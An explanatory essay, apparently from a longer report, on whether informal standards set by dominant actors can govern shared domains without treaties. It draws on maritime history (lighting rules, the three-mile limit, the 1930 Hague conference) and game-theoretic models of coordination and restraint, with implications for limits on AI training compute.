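# Whether informal standards held by dominant actors can govern shared domains without treaties

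## What is an informal standard, and what would it mean for one to govern?

In January 1863 the British government ordered its steamships to carry a white light at the masthead, a green light to starboard and a red one to port, and its sailing ships to carry only the coloured lights. By the end of 1864 more than thirty states, nearly every trading nation, had adopted the same rules, though no treaty obliged them to.

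An *informal standard* is a rule of conduct that states or firms follow although no treaty binds them to it. Such rules have developed in airspace, in orbit, in weapons testing and in banking, often because the few actors who did most of the activity adopted them first. Limits on training the most capable AI models, or on the chips and data-centre capacity that training needs (*compute*), might also hold without a treaty. Past cases can help predict whether they would, but only if it is clear what counts as a standard and what counts as success.

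### Five things that look alike

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. By itself, it binds only the states that join it. One example is the convention that set up the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. States adopted it in March 1948, but it entered into force only in March 1958 (Petrig 2022, *Unconventional Law for Unconventional Ships*).

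A *political commitment* is a promise between governments, written or spoken, that is not legally binding. Petrig mentions the Copenhagen Declaration on Anti-Doping in Sport, in which 193 states signalled that they intended to recognise and implement a code that private actors had drafted.

International lawyers are still working out where such promises end and treaties begin. In June 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body charged with codifying international law, proposed a definition of a non-legally binding international agreement. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) describes it as a written agreement whose participants are states or international organisations and which does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The participants' intention determines whether an agreement is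 binding, whatever its title, so a "memorandum of understanding" may be binding. Even a clause that disclaims legal force is only "normally sufficient" to show that an agreement is not binding, since the rest of the text may contradict it.

The committee's definition of a political commitment covers only written texts, though the committee noted that unwritten agreements can also be of either kind. The definition excludes private entities altogether, so a pledge by AI companies can be an informal standard but not a political commitment in this sense, regardless of how formally it is made or who receives it.

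*Customary international law* is law that forms when states generally follow a practice out of a sense of legal duty. The rule that shields one state from lawsuits in another state's courts is an example. A state can have legal duties under custom without having signed anything. The sense of duty separates custom from *mere habit*. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) give the example of governments rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state, which nobody believes the law requires.

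The last kind is the *domestic rule that other states copy*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Scotia*, a decision from the December 1871 term about a collision under the new lighting rules, traces the pattern back to the sea code of Rhodes, which applied only to Rhodians until other maritime nations adopted it because they thought it wise. Copying alone does not change any state's international duties, since each state enacts its own version and can repeal it. The judges said that no single nation can change the law of the sea. In their view, general acceptance had turned the copied lighting rules into law by 1867, so the rules went from a domestic order to a widely copied one to custom within about four years.

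J. C. Carter, the lawyer for the losing side, asked the judges how many nations must copy a practice before it becomes law, and they did not give him a number. The Commission, writing almost 150 years later, also declines to give one.

Petrig uses a related but narrower term, *informal law*. An instrument qualifies if it falls outside the recognised sources of international law, lays down a general rule rather than deciding a single case, guides conduct to some degree, and is made or endorsed by states or international organisations. "Informal standard" also covers customary law, which is a recognised source, and rules that companies keep among themselves without any government's endorsement. Both terms require a rule definite enough that an observer could recognise a breach. A habit does not meet that requirement, although from outside a habit and a well-kept standard can look the same for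 decades.

### Who is dominant, and what is shared

A *dominant actor* is a state or firm with a large share of the capacity for a given activity, whatever its power elsewhere. In shipping, the natural measure of capacity is tonnage. Petrig reports that the IMO's 174 member states represent 97.36 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, which is a better guide to the reach of the IMO's rules than the number of members. In AI training, the corresponding measure is compute.

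An actor's general power is a poor substitute for these measures. The Supreme Court's list of codes that grew into general sea law includes those of Rhodes, Amalfi, the Hanseatic League of trading towns and the France of Louis XIV. Only France would appear on most lists of great powers. The others had influence at sea because they traded there.

Distinguishing the two kinds of power also makes it easier to see why a rule spread. A state with a large army or market can pressure others to comply through threats unrelated to the activity. If a standard spread that way, its success is not evidence of what an actor could achieve just by running most of the ships or chips.

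The Commission makes a similar distinction for custom. When lawyers ask whether a practice is general, they must consider the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity or most concerned by the rule. The Commission warns in its commentary that the term does not refer to states' relative power. A state can be specially affected without being dominant. For example, navigation rules specially affect a small coastal state even if it has no merchant fleet and isn't dominant in any area.

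A body that writes a standard doesn't have to be dominant itself. Classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ship construction, have expertise but operate no fleets. The IMO gives some of their rules authority. For some types of ship, it sets goals by treaty, checks the private rule sets against those goals and publishes the ones that conform. Petrig thinks the rules that pass this check have effects similar to those of formal law.

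A *shared domain* is a space or activity in which one actor's conduct affects others and no single government controls everyone. The high seas are the standard example because they lie outside all territory. Law still applies there. The Supreme Court regarded an American ship at sea as, for some purposes, part of American territory, and it accepted that British rules control a British ship. But when an American ship and a British ship meet, neither government's statutes bind the other's vessel. The same problem arises in orbit, which also lies outside all territory.

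AI training is a shared domain in a weaker sense than the ocean, because each data centre is on some state's territory, under its government's full authority, and only the risks and products of the models cross the border. An informal limit is easier to keep in one respect, since the host government could turn it into domestic law and send inspectors, which no government can do for every ship on the ocean. But other governments have no right to enter the building, so the limit is harder to keep when they must judge from outside what the chips are doing or take the host's word for it. The 1863 rules required a steamer's masthead light to be visible from at least five miles away on a dark night, but foreign governments have no comparable signal of how large a training run is.

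### Three tests of whether a standard governs

Many standards exist on paper and are often cited by officials, but a standard *governs* a shared domain only if it meets three conditions. The actors that wrote it must follow it even when doing so hurts their interests, actors that had no part in writing it must follow it too, and it must survive an open challenge.

Dominant actors tend to write rules that suit them, so their obedience in easy times is weak evidence that the rules govern them. Obedience against their interests is better evidence. In the 1871 case, the American owners of a sunken sailing ship sued the owners of a British steamer in an American court and lost. Their ship had shown a white light, which both American and British rules forbade on sailing vessels. The court held an American ship to the common rule, but the United States gave up little, because private owners bore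 the loss and the judges thought the steamer would have been blameless under the older sea law anyway. A harder test would be whether a government gives up a weapon, a fishing ground or a technical lead because its own standard requires it.

It is easy to overstate how far outsiders obey a standard. The 193 signatures on the Copenhagen Declaration record what governments intended to do about doping, which may differ from what they did. Compliance also shows little when an outsider has no means of breaking the rule. A state with no large data centres complies with a limit on large training runs in the same way that a state with no ships complies with rules about ships' lights. When the Commission assesses custom, it holds that the states counted should include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule. For AI, that means looking at the actors who could exceed the limit and did not help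 to write it.

An open challenge occurs when an actor with real capacity breaks the rule in public or denies that it exists. Secret cheating is not an open challenge, because an actor that hides a breach usually expects others to object. Nor is an excuse. The International Court of Justice has held, in a passage the Commission quotes, that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within the rule, whether or not the excuse is good.

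After an open challenge to a standard, the evidence is whether others protest, retaliate, keep complying or follow the challenger. Silence is harder to interpret, and the Commission treats it as acceptance only where states knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had reason to. Those conditions were easy to meet when a government publicly announced a change of rules, but they may well not be met when a breach happens inside a closed building.

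A rule may last because nobody wanted to break it, so long survival alone does not pass any of these tests. In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made this argument about customary law as a whole. They examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, prize (the capture of ships and cargo in wartime) and maritime jurisdiction, and found that most of the supposed rules reflected a coincidence of interest, in which each state did what it would have done anyway. They attributed the rest to coercion by the strong or to repeated dealings between pairs of states, in which each side held back as long as the other did.

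Goldsmith and Posner's conclusions are contested, and *Game Theory and Customary International Law* is a direct response to them. Four traditional fields probably cannot settle how custom works in general. But the warning about persistence holds even if Goldsmith and Posner were wrong about custom. A captain who shows the right lights is less likely to be hit by another ship, so a lighting rule could last for a century without tempting many people to break it. A limit on AI training requires a developer to give up something it wants, so the lighting rule's long life would be weak evidence that such a limit could last.

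A long record is not necessary either. The Commission requires no particular duration for custom, although some time must pass. The relevant evidence in any historical case is a moment when somebody had both a reason and the ability to break the rule. A standard that was followed in two such moments over five years has a better record than one that went fifty years without any.

### Replacing a treaty or preparing one

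Some informal standards govern indefinitely without a treaty, while others govern only until states write the rule into one. The *Draft conclusions* recognise this second path, in which conduct comes before the treaty text. A treaty may codify custom that already exists or give definite form to custom that was still emerging during negotiations.

Such a case is a limited success for the informal standard. Once the treaty is in force, its parties may be obeying the treaty rather than the standard, so their compliance is no longer evidence that the standard could stand alone. The Commission faces a similar problem when it asks whether a treaty has generated new custom. It gives particular value to the conduct of states outside the treaty and to the parties' dealings with them. The same approach works for informal standards, where the useful evidence is conduct before the treaty and the conduct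 of non-parties after it.

Some informal standards remain tied to treaties. IMO recommendations are not binding, yet Petrig cites scholars who consider the impact of some of them virtually equal to that of treaty obligations. One reason is that IMO treaties refer to recommendations in footnotes. The footnoted text stays non-binding, but the parties must set national standards that are at least equivalent to it, and Petrig argues that the link strengthens the recommendation. This example is good evidence for pairing informal standards with treaties, but it provides almost no evidence that standards can govern without them.

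For AI, the distinction affects how long a limit on training would have to last. A limit meant to prepare a treaty must hold through the negotiations and until the treaty takes effect, which for the IMO's own convention was ten years after adoption. A limit meant to replace a treaty would have to last indefinitely, even as different states and firms become dominant.

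## Why would a state follow a rule it never signed?

A state may follow such a rule because it would gain nothing by breaking it, because a stronger state would punish it, because others bear most of the burden, or because its officials think the rule is right. Knowing the reason helps predict how the rule could fail. For example, threats stop working when the state making them loses strength or interest. A rule that is convenient for everyone lasts until a new technology makes something else more convenient.

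### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

In a *coordination problem*, each actor does best by following the same rule as the others. Two ships that meet head-on pass safely if both turn right or both turn left. If every other captain turns right, a captain who turns left risks a collision and gains nothing. Game theorists call this pattern a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no actor can do better by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Once captains expect each other to turn right, no one has to enforce the rule.

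The hard part of coordinating without an agreement is arriving at the same expectation. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York without being able to arrange it. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) explains such results by *focal points*, options that people choose because they stand out and because they expect others to notice them too. A dominant actor's practice can be a focal point. If half the ships a captain meets follow one state's rule, he has good reason to follow it too, even if his own government never signed it.

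*Coincidence of interest* looks the same from outside, but the state's choice doesn't depend on what others do. To tell the two apart, one can ask what the state would do if everyone else dropped the rule. A captain would soon change sides if other captains did, while a state with no long-range fishing fleet would still stay out of distant waters.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, defines cooperation narrowly. In tacit cooperation, one party takes a chance expecting another to take a similar chance, so each can be betrayed. A state that simply makes its best choice given what the others do takes no such chance, even if its conduct is orderly and predictable. Much of what looks like international cooperation therefore doesn't meet his definition.

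### How power picks the rule

States can agree that they need a common rule and still disagree about which one. Suppose two states must divide radio frequencies. Plan A is worth 4 to the first state and 2 to the second, plan B is worth 2 and 4, and without a common plan interference leaves both with 0. Each state prefers the other's plan to no plan. But if the first state can build its transmitters for plan A early, the second must choose between 2 and 0, so it will accept plan A.

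In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that for much of the history of international communications, states had little trouble reaching the *Pareto frontier*, the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. He argued that they fought over which of these arrangements to choose, and that relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome. Before the 1970s, the allocation of radio frequencies caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid interference. New technologies then changed both interests and power, and states began to dispute who got what.

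In Krasner's account, dominance does not necessarily produce standards. States disagreed about basic principles in cross-border radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), and power was very uneven. No common rules developed, and the stronger states did what they liked. A state that can get what it wants alone has little reason to bind itself, even informally. Krasner found that rules formed where states faced a coordination problem and power was more evenly spread.

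His argument also implies that a state can comply with a rule while preferring another. The second state in the example follows plan A faithfully, but would switch to plan B if it ever gained the power to move first. A coordination rule can therefore be stable until the balance of power shifts, when states that had never broken it may challenge it.

### Rules that a stronger state enforces

Coercion reduces what a state gains by breaking the rule. *A Theory of Customary International Law*, by Goldsmith and Posner, compares coercion to predatory pricing, in which a monopolist sells at a loss to drive out a small rival. The monopolist may lose more money this way than the rival could have cost it. The strategy is profitable only if it deters other firms from entering the market. Similarly, a naval power might spend more on punishing a small state than it lost from the breach, because it expects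 the punishment to deter other small states.

A strong state's threat of punishment can make outsiders obey a rule they had no part in writing, but it doesn't make the strong state obey. The threat also depends on the strong state noticing a breach and caring enough to respond. It is less believable if the outsider has strong allies or something the strong state needs.

Goldsmith and Posner doubted that customary rules govern the behaviour of many states at once. They attributed apparent compliance to coinciding interests, coercion, or repeated dealings between pairs of states. Their doubt is plausible because punishment is harder to target in a large group. Two states can each punish the other by withdrawing their own restraint, but in a group of fifty, a state that drops the rule to punish one cheat also harms the 48 that complied. Still, self-interested states can cooperate in larger groups,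 as a simple example of cost-sharing shows.

### A leader or a small group that pays

*Hegemonic stability theory* is the view that the concentration of power in one dominant state helps strong international rules develop (Keohane, 1982, *The demand for international regimes*). The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the idea its best-known form in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. He argued that a stable world economy needs a leader able and willing to bear the costs, as Britain had been in the nineteenth century and the United States became only after the Second World War. On this view, a leader is needed because stability is a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. Each state would rather leave the expense to others, so nobody provides stability unless one state is large enough to find it worth paying for alone.

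In a simple example, ten equal states can each spend 10 to join a scheme, such as patrolling a strait. Each participant's effort gives every state, including the participant, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would spend 10 to get back 3, so no state acts alone.

| Participants | Net gain of each participant | Gain of each outsider | Gain of a participant that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0, as the scheme ends |
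| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0, as the scheme ends |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12, as the other four carry on |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders | 27, as the other nine carry on |

With four participants, each receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the remaining three would each receive 9 and pay 10. They would each lose 1, so they would stop paying, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. The group of four is therefore *self-enforcing*, because no member gains by leaving and nobody outside has to punish anyone. A group of five is not self-enforcing, since a member that leaves gains 12 instead of 5 while the other four keep paying.

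The example shows how a few states can sustain a rule without a treaty or a leader, but the ten states together gain only 80 when four participate (2 for each participant and 12 for each of the six outsiders), compared with 200 if all ten took part. The outsiders also do much better than the participants, so every state would prefer to be one of the six. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion about environmental agreements in 1994. In his models, a self-enforcing agreement could have many members only when full cooperation would have gained little over no cooperation.

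The group can be smaller when each participant contributes more. If each one's effort gave every state 6 instead of 3, two participants would be enough. If it gave 12, one state would gain 2 by acting alone, as Kindleberger's leader does, and the other nine would get 12 each without contributing. A domain with a few very large actors therefore needs fewer of them to agree, which is the main theoretical reason to expect that dominant actors can start a standard.

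The example assumes that the states can see who has left, that they can stop paying without further loss, and that they really would stop. The last assumption matters most, because the fourth state would leave if it expected the other three to complain but keep paying. The example also explains only why the rule exists. The six outsiders benefit without doing anything, so if governing the domain requires them to follow the rule too, they must have some other reason to do so.

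Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated two versions of the theory that its supporters had treated as one. In the benevolent version, the leader provides the good and others enjoy it free, while in the coercive version, the leader makes them contribute. Both versions require the issue to be a public good and assume that states cannot act collectively without the leader. If the second assumption is false, as the group of four illustrates, several middle-sized states can replace one large one, so a leader's decline need not end cooperation. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with that conclusion but thought Snidal's argument for it was ill-founded, so they built a different model to support it.

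Keohane had another reason to doubt that rules need a permanent leader. Once rules exist, they give states information about each other and make new agreements easier to reach, so states may want to keep them even after the power that created them has declined. He developed this argument at length in *After Hegemony* (1984). History can't settle whether rules need a leader, because the theory that they do was based on two cases, Britain and the United States, and almost any account of leadership can be fitted to two cases.

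### Restraint and the time it takes to catch a cheat

In a *restraint problem*, all gain if all hold back, but each gains more by breaking the rule alone. Unlike in the cost-sharing example with four participants, where no member was tempted to leave, the temptation here is permanent. Each side follows the rule only because it fears that the others will otherwise stop holding back.

Suppose two rivals could each build a weapon. In every period, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single period, each does best to build, whatever the other does. Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and each side holds back until it detects a breach and then builds forever.

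Whether restraint survives depends on two numbers. The *discount factor*, *d*, measures how much an actor cares about the future. At *d* = 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. The *detection lag*, *k*, is the number of periods before others can see a breach and respond. An actor that cheats gets 5 per period for *k* periods and 1 per period after that.

Holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth (5 − 4*d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore holds if 3 is at least 5 − 4*d*^*k*, which means

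*d*^*k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a cheating state gains in each period before it is discovered, and the denominator is how much better off it is while cheating undetected than after both sides have abandoned the rule.

At *d* = 0.9, restraint holds with a detection lag of six periods, since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53, but fails with a lag of seven, where the figure is 0.48. Restraint is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth about 28.7 with a six-period lag and 30.9 with a seven-period lag. So a fairly small delay in detection can give an actor that would otherwise comply a reason to cheat, even if its character and aims stay the same.

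The size of the prize matters even more. If cheating while the other side complies brings 20 per period instead of 5, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. Restraint then holds if the other side responds after one period but fails if it takes two, because *d*^*k* falls to 0.81. Greater patience adds little when the prize is large. Raising *d* to 0.95 extends the longest workable lag from six periods to thirteen for the small prize, but only from one to two for the large one. For an actor that expects a very large advantage from breaking a rule, restraint therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly a violation would be detected.

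These figures make restraint look easier to sustain than it is, because they assume that retaliation is permanent. Permanent retaliation also hurts the side that retaliates, which gets 1 per period when it could have had 3. Both sides would soon have reason to reconcile, and a cheat who foresees that will fear the punishment less. If retaliation is temporary and both sides then return to the rule, it must last much longer as the lag grows. In the original example with *d* = 0.9, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating that others detect after one period. With a lag of six periods, retaliation must last at least 21 periods.

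The model also assumes that detection is certain once the lag has passed, that nobody raises a false alarm, that the two sides are equal and that neither knows when the game will end. If they knew, neither would have a reason to hold back in the final period, and therefore none in the period before, and so on back to the start. Finally, the model assumes that the cheat gets only the ordinary payoff of 1 after discovery. If cheating gives it a lasting lead, the condition becomes harder to meet.

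### Believing in the rule

Some states follow rules because their officials think that breaking them would be wrong, or unworthy of the kind of state they want to be. In a 1998 article on international norms, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of how such beliefs spread. Committed individuals and groups, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others before the tipping point, particularly those without which the norm would make no practical sense.

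Whether states regard a rule as right may depend on how it was made. Finnemore and Stephen Toope, in an article that Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, argue that law has influence partly because it is legitimate, fits what people already do, and is made with the participation of those it governs. If they are right, rules that a few dominant actors write for everyone start at a disadvantage. Outsiders may comply to coordinate with others or out of fear, without ever regarding the rules as right.

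The restraint example gives a rough idea of how much belief can help sustain a rule. Suppose that bad conscience or criticism at home reduces a government's payoff by 1 in each period that it cheats while others comply. Cheating alone is then worth 4 instead of 5, the threshold falls from 0.5 to one third, and at *d* = 0.9 the longest workable lag rises from six periods to ten. If the prize is 20, the same reduction lowers the threshold only from 0.895 to 0.889, and restraint still fails at a lag of two. Belief of ordinary strength can therefore protect a rule when the temptation to cheat is moderate, but it would have to be much stronger when the prize is very large.

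Belief is also hard to observe, because governments give principled reasons for conduct that suits them anyway.

### Why states leave promises informal

States that reach an understanding could write it into a treaty. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that they so often choose forms that make their promises less credible, since international law already has few means of enforcing promises. The choice is common even for the United States, which has as much power as any state to insist on treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) draws on two databases that together hold more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements involving the United States.

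Lipson argues that informality removes obstacles. An informal agreement can take effect quickly because no parliament has to ratify it. It attracts less attention, so agencies can settle a matter with their foreign counterparts without opening it to domestic opponents. The parties can also revise it when circumstances change, so negotiators need not foresee every contingency. These advantages are greatest where technology changes quickly and nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. A state that guards its sovereignty can also accept a weaker commitment more easily.

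Another advantage of informal agreements, according to an argument by Jacob Cogan cited in Koremenos (2011), is that they can give authority to the strong when states could not formally admit the difference in power. Treaties tend to present their parties as equals, and a government that would never sign a text granting a rival special rights may quietly tolerate an informal arrangement that grants them. Koremenos noted that scholars had done very little systematic testing of such ideas.

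The drawback of informal promises is that they are easier to abandon and reveal less about a government's intentions. Lipson thinks the language of "binding" obligation is misleading, because the parties to a treaty have to enforce it themselves, just as they would an informal bargain. In his view, a treaty publicly stakes a state's reputation and so makes a breach more politically damaging. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists similar reasons why negotiators might want a binding text, and adds that it may allow them to use domestic courts. In the restraint example, a treaty reduces the gain from cheating, and it also shortens the lag if it provides for inspectors. Whether treaties actually improve compliance is a separate, empirical question.

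Concern for reputation does not always secure compliance either. Lipson observes that unseen breaches do not harm a state's reputation, that others may excuse a breach if the terms were vague, and that some states have little reputation to lose. Vagueness is a particular danger for tacit bargains. Under the postwar monetary system, the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. It could keep the promise only because European central banks tacitly agreed not to ask for much of the gold. According to Lipson, Germany and France stopped honoring that agreement because they believed that the United States had already broken its own tacit promise to restrain inflation. Nobody had written down how much inflation was too much. Other scholars give more weight to American domestic politics in explaining the system's collapse.

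But an informal rule can be precise. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) set detailed limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, but the United States never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that it "would not undercut" the agreement if the Soviet Union reciprocated. President Reagan criticised the treaty and accused the Soviets of violating it, yet both sides, according to Lipson, restricted certain categories of weapons to stay within its limits. They did so during a major American arms build-up, when the limits were more likely to be inconvenient. This is a better example of informal restraint than most, but conditions were unusually favourable because diplomats had already negotiated a full treaty text and each side watched the other's missiles closely.

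Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* offers a less optimistic model, in which informal arrangements neither enforce themselves nor convey useful information about the parties' intentions. They can still last when the temptation to cheat is modest, provided that states have a worthwhile alternative if the arrangement fails.

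## How long did the naval powers' three-mile limit last, and why did it fail?

Under the three-mile limit, a coastal state was sovereign over the sea within three nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres) of its shore. This area was its *territorial waters*, and everything beyond it was the high seas. Most maritime states followed the rule for about a century, from the end of the Napoleonic Wars until 1930, when a conference in The Hague showed that it lacked the support to become a treaty. Support for it declined over the next fifty years, and in 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set the maximum width of territorial waters at twelve nautical miles.

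The three-mile limit is a harder test of informal standards than ships' lights because states could gain by breaking it. A government that claimed a wider belt of sea could keep out foreign trawlers, search more ships for contraband and keep foreign warships further away. The strongest naval powers wanted the belt narrow for the same reasons.

### From cannon range to a fixed distance

The limit grew out of the *cannon-shot rule*, under which a state controlled the water that guns on its shore could reach. Koh (1987), in *The Origins of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea*, points out two defects: a coast without guns had no territorial waters, and the width of the belt depended on the guns. The Scandinavian states used fixed distances instead, and by the mid-eighteenth century they claimed one marine league, which for them meant four miles. In 1761, after a French privateer had seized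 two British ships off Jutland, France told Denmark that it would accept a continuous belt three miles wide. The Italian writer Ferdinando Galiani proposed the same figure in 1782, arguing that no shell could fly further.

According to the historian Sayre Swarztrauber, the United States was the first state to write a three-mile limit into its own law. On 8 November 1793 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, told Britain and France that his government was provisionally setting the limit of its waters at three miles, and Congress passed an act to the same effect in 1794. The United States had no navy at the time, and it adopted the rule before the greatest naval power championed it.

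Britain had claimed much wider waters when its navy was weaker. The Stuart kings asserted sovereignty over all the seas around the British Isles, and Britain dropped these claims in the early eighteenth century, once it had naval supremacy and open seas suited it better. It kept wide customs powers for longer, asserting jurisdiction up to 300 miles out in the early nineteenth century. In 1850 its officers seized the *Petit Jules*, a French smuggling vessel, about 23 miles off the Isle of Wight. Apart from disputes over bays, that was the last time Britain used such powers against a foreign vessel beyond three miles. Britain gave up some customs enforcement to follow its own rule, but its warships, merchants and trawlers gained far more from narrow limits off other countries' coasts.

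By 1900 about twenty states used the three-mile limit, among them Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Sellars (2025), in *End of the Old Order*, disputes an older count that had twenty of twenty-one states accepting it. That count left out the claims of about a dozen Latin American states and wrongly included Sweden and Norway, which claimed four miles. Spain and Portugal claimed six, Uruguay five and Mexico nine. Even at the height of its power in the nineteenth century, Britain never got these states to adopt the three-mile limit.

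### Seals and liquor

The most informative disputes before 1930 involved the United States, which supported the rule but twice had interests beyond three miles. After buying Alaska in 1867, it passed laws to protect the fur seals of the Bering Sea, and from 1886 it seized several British-owned sealing vessels on the high seas. Britain protested, and in 1892 the two governments signed a treaty to arbitrate. The tribunal held that the United States neither owned the seals nor had a right to protect them outside the three-mile limit, but it also set sealing regulations for both countries. The rule held against a large state with an interest in breaking it, though the treaty helped, as did regulations that gave the United States part of what it wanted.

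Prohibition caused the second dispute. The Tariff Act of 1922 allowed the American coastguard to stop and search ships within twelve miles of the coast, and Britain protested whenever the coastguard intercepted British ships beyond three. In 1924 the two governments signed a convention that let the Americans board suspected smugglers within one hour's sailing of the shore and let British ships carry sealed alcohol through American waters. Britain accepted the vague one-hour measure because it did not want to recognise a twelve-mile zone. The convention preserved the three-mile limit in principle, and no third state could invoke its exception for the Americans.

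The exception proved hard to police. In March 1929 the coastguard chased the *I'm Alone*, a British schooner registered in Canada, for two days across the Gulf of Mexico and sank it, drowning one of the crew. In 1935 the two commissioners who heard the case ordered the United States to apologise and pay Canada $25,000 for the sinking, but they did not settle whether the coastguard had the right to begin a chase outside territorial waters.

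### What Britain wanted at The Hague

In March 1930 the League of Nations opened a conference in The Hague to write treaties on several subjects, including territorial waters. British officials had mixed feelings about the conference. Britain had long relied on custom, and Sellars reports that it would have preferred to have the Permanent Court of International Justice settle disputes case by case. At a conference, "many States having little or no maritime interests" would have a vote.

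Maurice Gwyer, the government lawyer who led the British delegation, gave three reasons Britain wanted territorial waters kept narrow. The navy could not operate in other states' territorial waters in wartime, merchant ships wanted as little foreign control as possible, and British trawlers fished off foreign coasts to feed a population that ate a lot of fish. His committee feared that any concession on the three-mile limit would lead to many new claims.

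Britain also opposed the *contiguous zone*, a further belt where the coastal state could enforce certain laws, such as those on customs and health, without being sovereign. The Board of Trade thought rival states would use such zones to harass British shipping. Britain and its dominions had the most to lose because they owned about a third of the world's shipping and about half of its ocean-going tonnage. Their shipping was also losing money, because the freight index had fallen by a fifth since 1913 while operating costs had risen by 70 per cent. The day before the conference opened, the Cabinet heard the argument that having no convention would be better than having one with wider zones, and it told Gwyer to hold to three miles. He could allow exceptions only through agreements with individual states.

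### Why nobody could compel anybody

When the delegates stated their positions on 3 April, eleven supported three miles without a contiguous zone, although about half of them would have accepted one. Eight wanted three miles with a zone. Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden wanted four miles, and twelve states, most of them from Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, wanted six. Together, the two three-mile groups had 19 of the 35 states in the British tally, a bare majority, but a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes in committee.

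Gwyer argued that the number of states was the wrong measure. The states that used the three-mile limit owned about 80 per cent of the world's tonnage, he said, and their agreement could not reasonably be ignored. The Italian delegate, Amedeo Giannini, answered that "the British case is worth no more than my own". By tonnage, the suitable measure of capacity in shipping, the rule's supporters were dominant by a wide margin, but this did not help them in a committee where each state had one vote.

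Britain also could not make up for the missing votes with pressure. It had come out of the First World War deep in debt, it now shared naval primacy with the United States, and European competitors were taking its shipping business. The other states could not compel Britain either. They could have outvoted it on the contiguous zone, where it stood almost alone, but Britain could have stayed out of the treaty. The American delegate proposed that the committee give up on a convention and write a report instead. The report set out thirteen non-binding draft articles, none of which settled the width.

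In 1950 the Foreign Office concluded that its predecessors had made "a capital mistake" by refusing the contiguous zone, since accepting it might have won votes for the three-mile limit. Sellars is sceptical because even with the votes of both groups of three-mile states, Britain would have needed at least five or six more from states that would have had to give up either a mile or half of their territorial waters.

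The failure to agree on a treaty in 1930 weakened the three-mile limit by revealing which states did not accept it. Until then, a government could believe, or claim to believe, that nearly every state did. Swarztrauber argued that the great powers had also shown that they would no longer enforce the rule. Koh lists nineteen states that adopted some kind of contiguous zone over the next ten years, by domestic decree or by treaty.

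### The United States breaks the pattern

After the Second World War the United States had the strongest navy and replaced Britain as the main defender of narrow territorial waters, but it was less consistent. On 28 September 1945 President Truman issued two proclamations. One claimed jurisdiction over the natural resources of the *continental shelf*, the shallow seabed extending from the coast, which an accompanying press release described as reaching a depth of about 200 metres. The other announced fishery conservation zones on the high seas, which the United States would set up by agreement with any states whose nationals traditionally fished there.

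Neither Truman proclamation widened American territorial waters, and the United States consulted twelve governments before issuing them. Britain welcomed the shelf claim and reluctantly accepted the fisheries claim. But Scharf's *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf* (2013) calls the shelf claim a radical departure from earlier law. Domestic oil companies had pressed for it, according to *The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1998), a short official history by the UN Division for Ocean Affairs and the Law of the Sea.

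Other states copied the method but ignored the restrictions. Mexico issued its own proclamation within about a month, and in 1946 Argentina claimed both its shelf and the water above it. By 1949, important states in the Persian Gulf and in Central and South America had also made shelf claims, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The west coast of South America has little shelf to claim because the seabed drops away steeply, so in 1947 Chile and Peru each declared a 200-mile zone instead. Ecuador joined them in the Santiago Declaration of 1952.

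Swarztrauber thought the Latin American governments already wanted to keep American fishing boats away and that Truman had given them a pretext. That seems likely, but a pretext matters when a rule is informal. Each challenger could present its claim as an extension of what the leading naval power had just done, and the United States could not easily call unilateral claims illegitimate.

### One vote short of six miles

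The United Nations tried to settle the width of the territorial sea in Geneva in 1958. Delegates proposed widths from three miles to 200. The United States first suggested three miles with an exclusive fishing zone out to twelve, but it and Britain soon saw that three miles had no chance and moved to six. No proposal on the width won two-thirds of the votes. The conference did adopt four conventions, which accepted the continental shelf and a contiguous zone reaching twelve miles from the coast.

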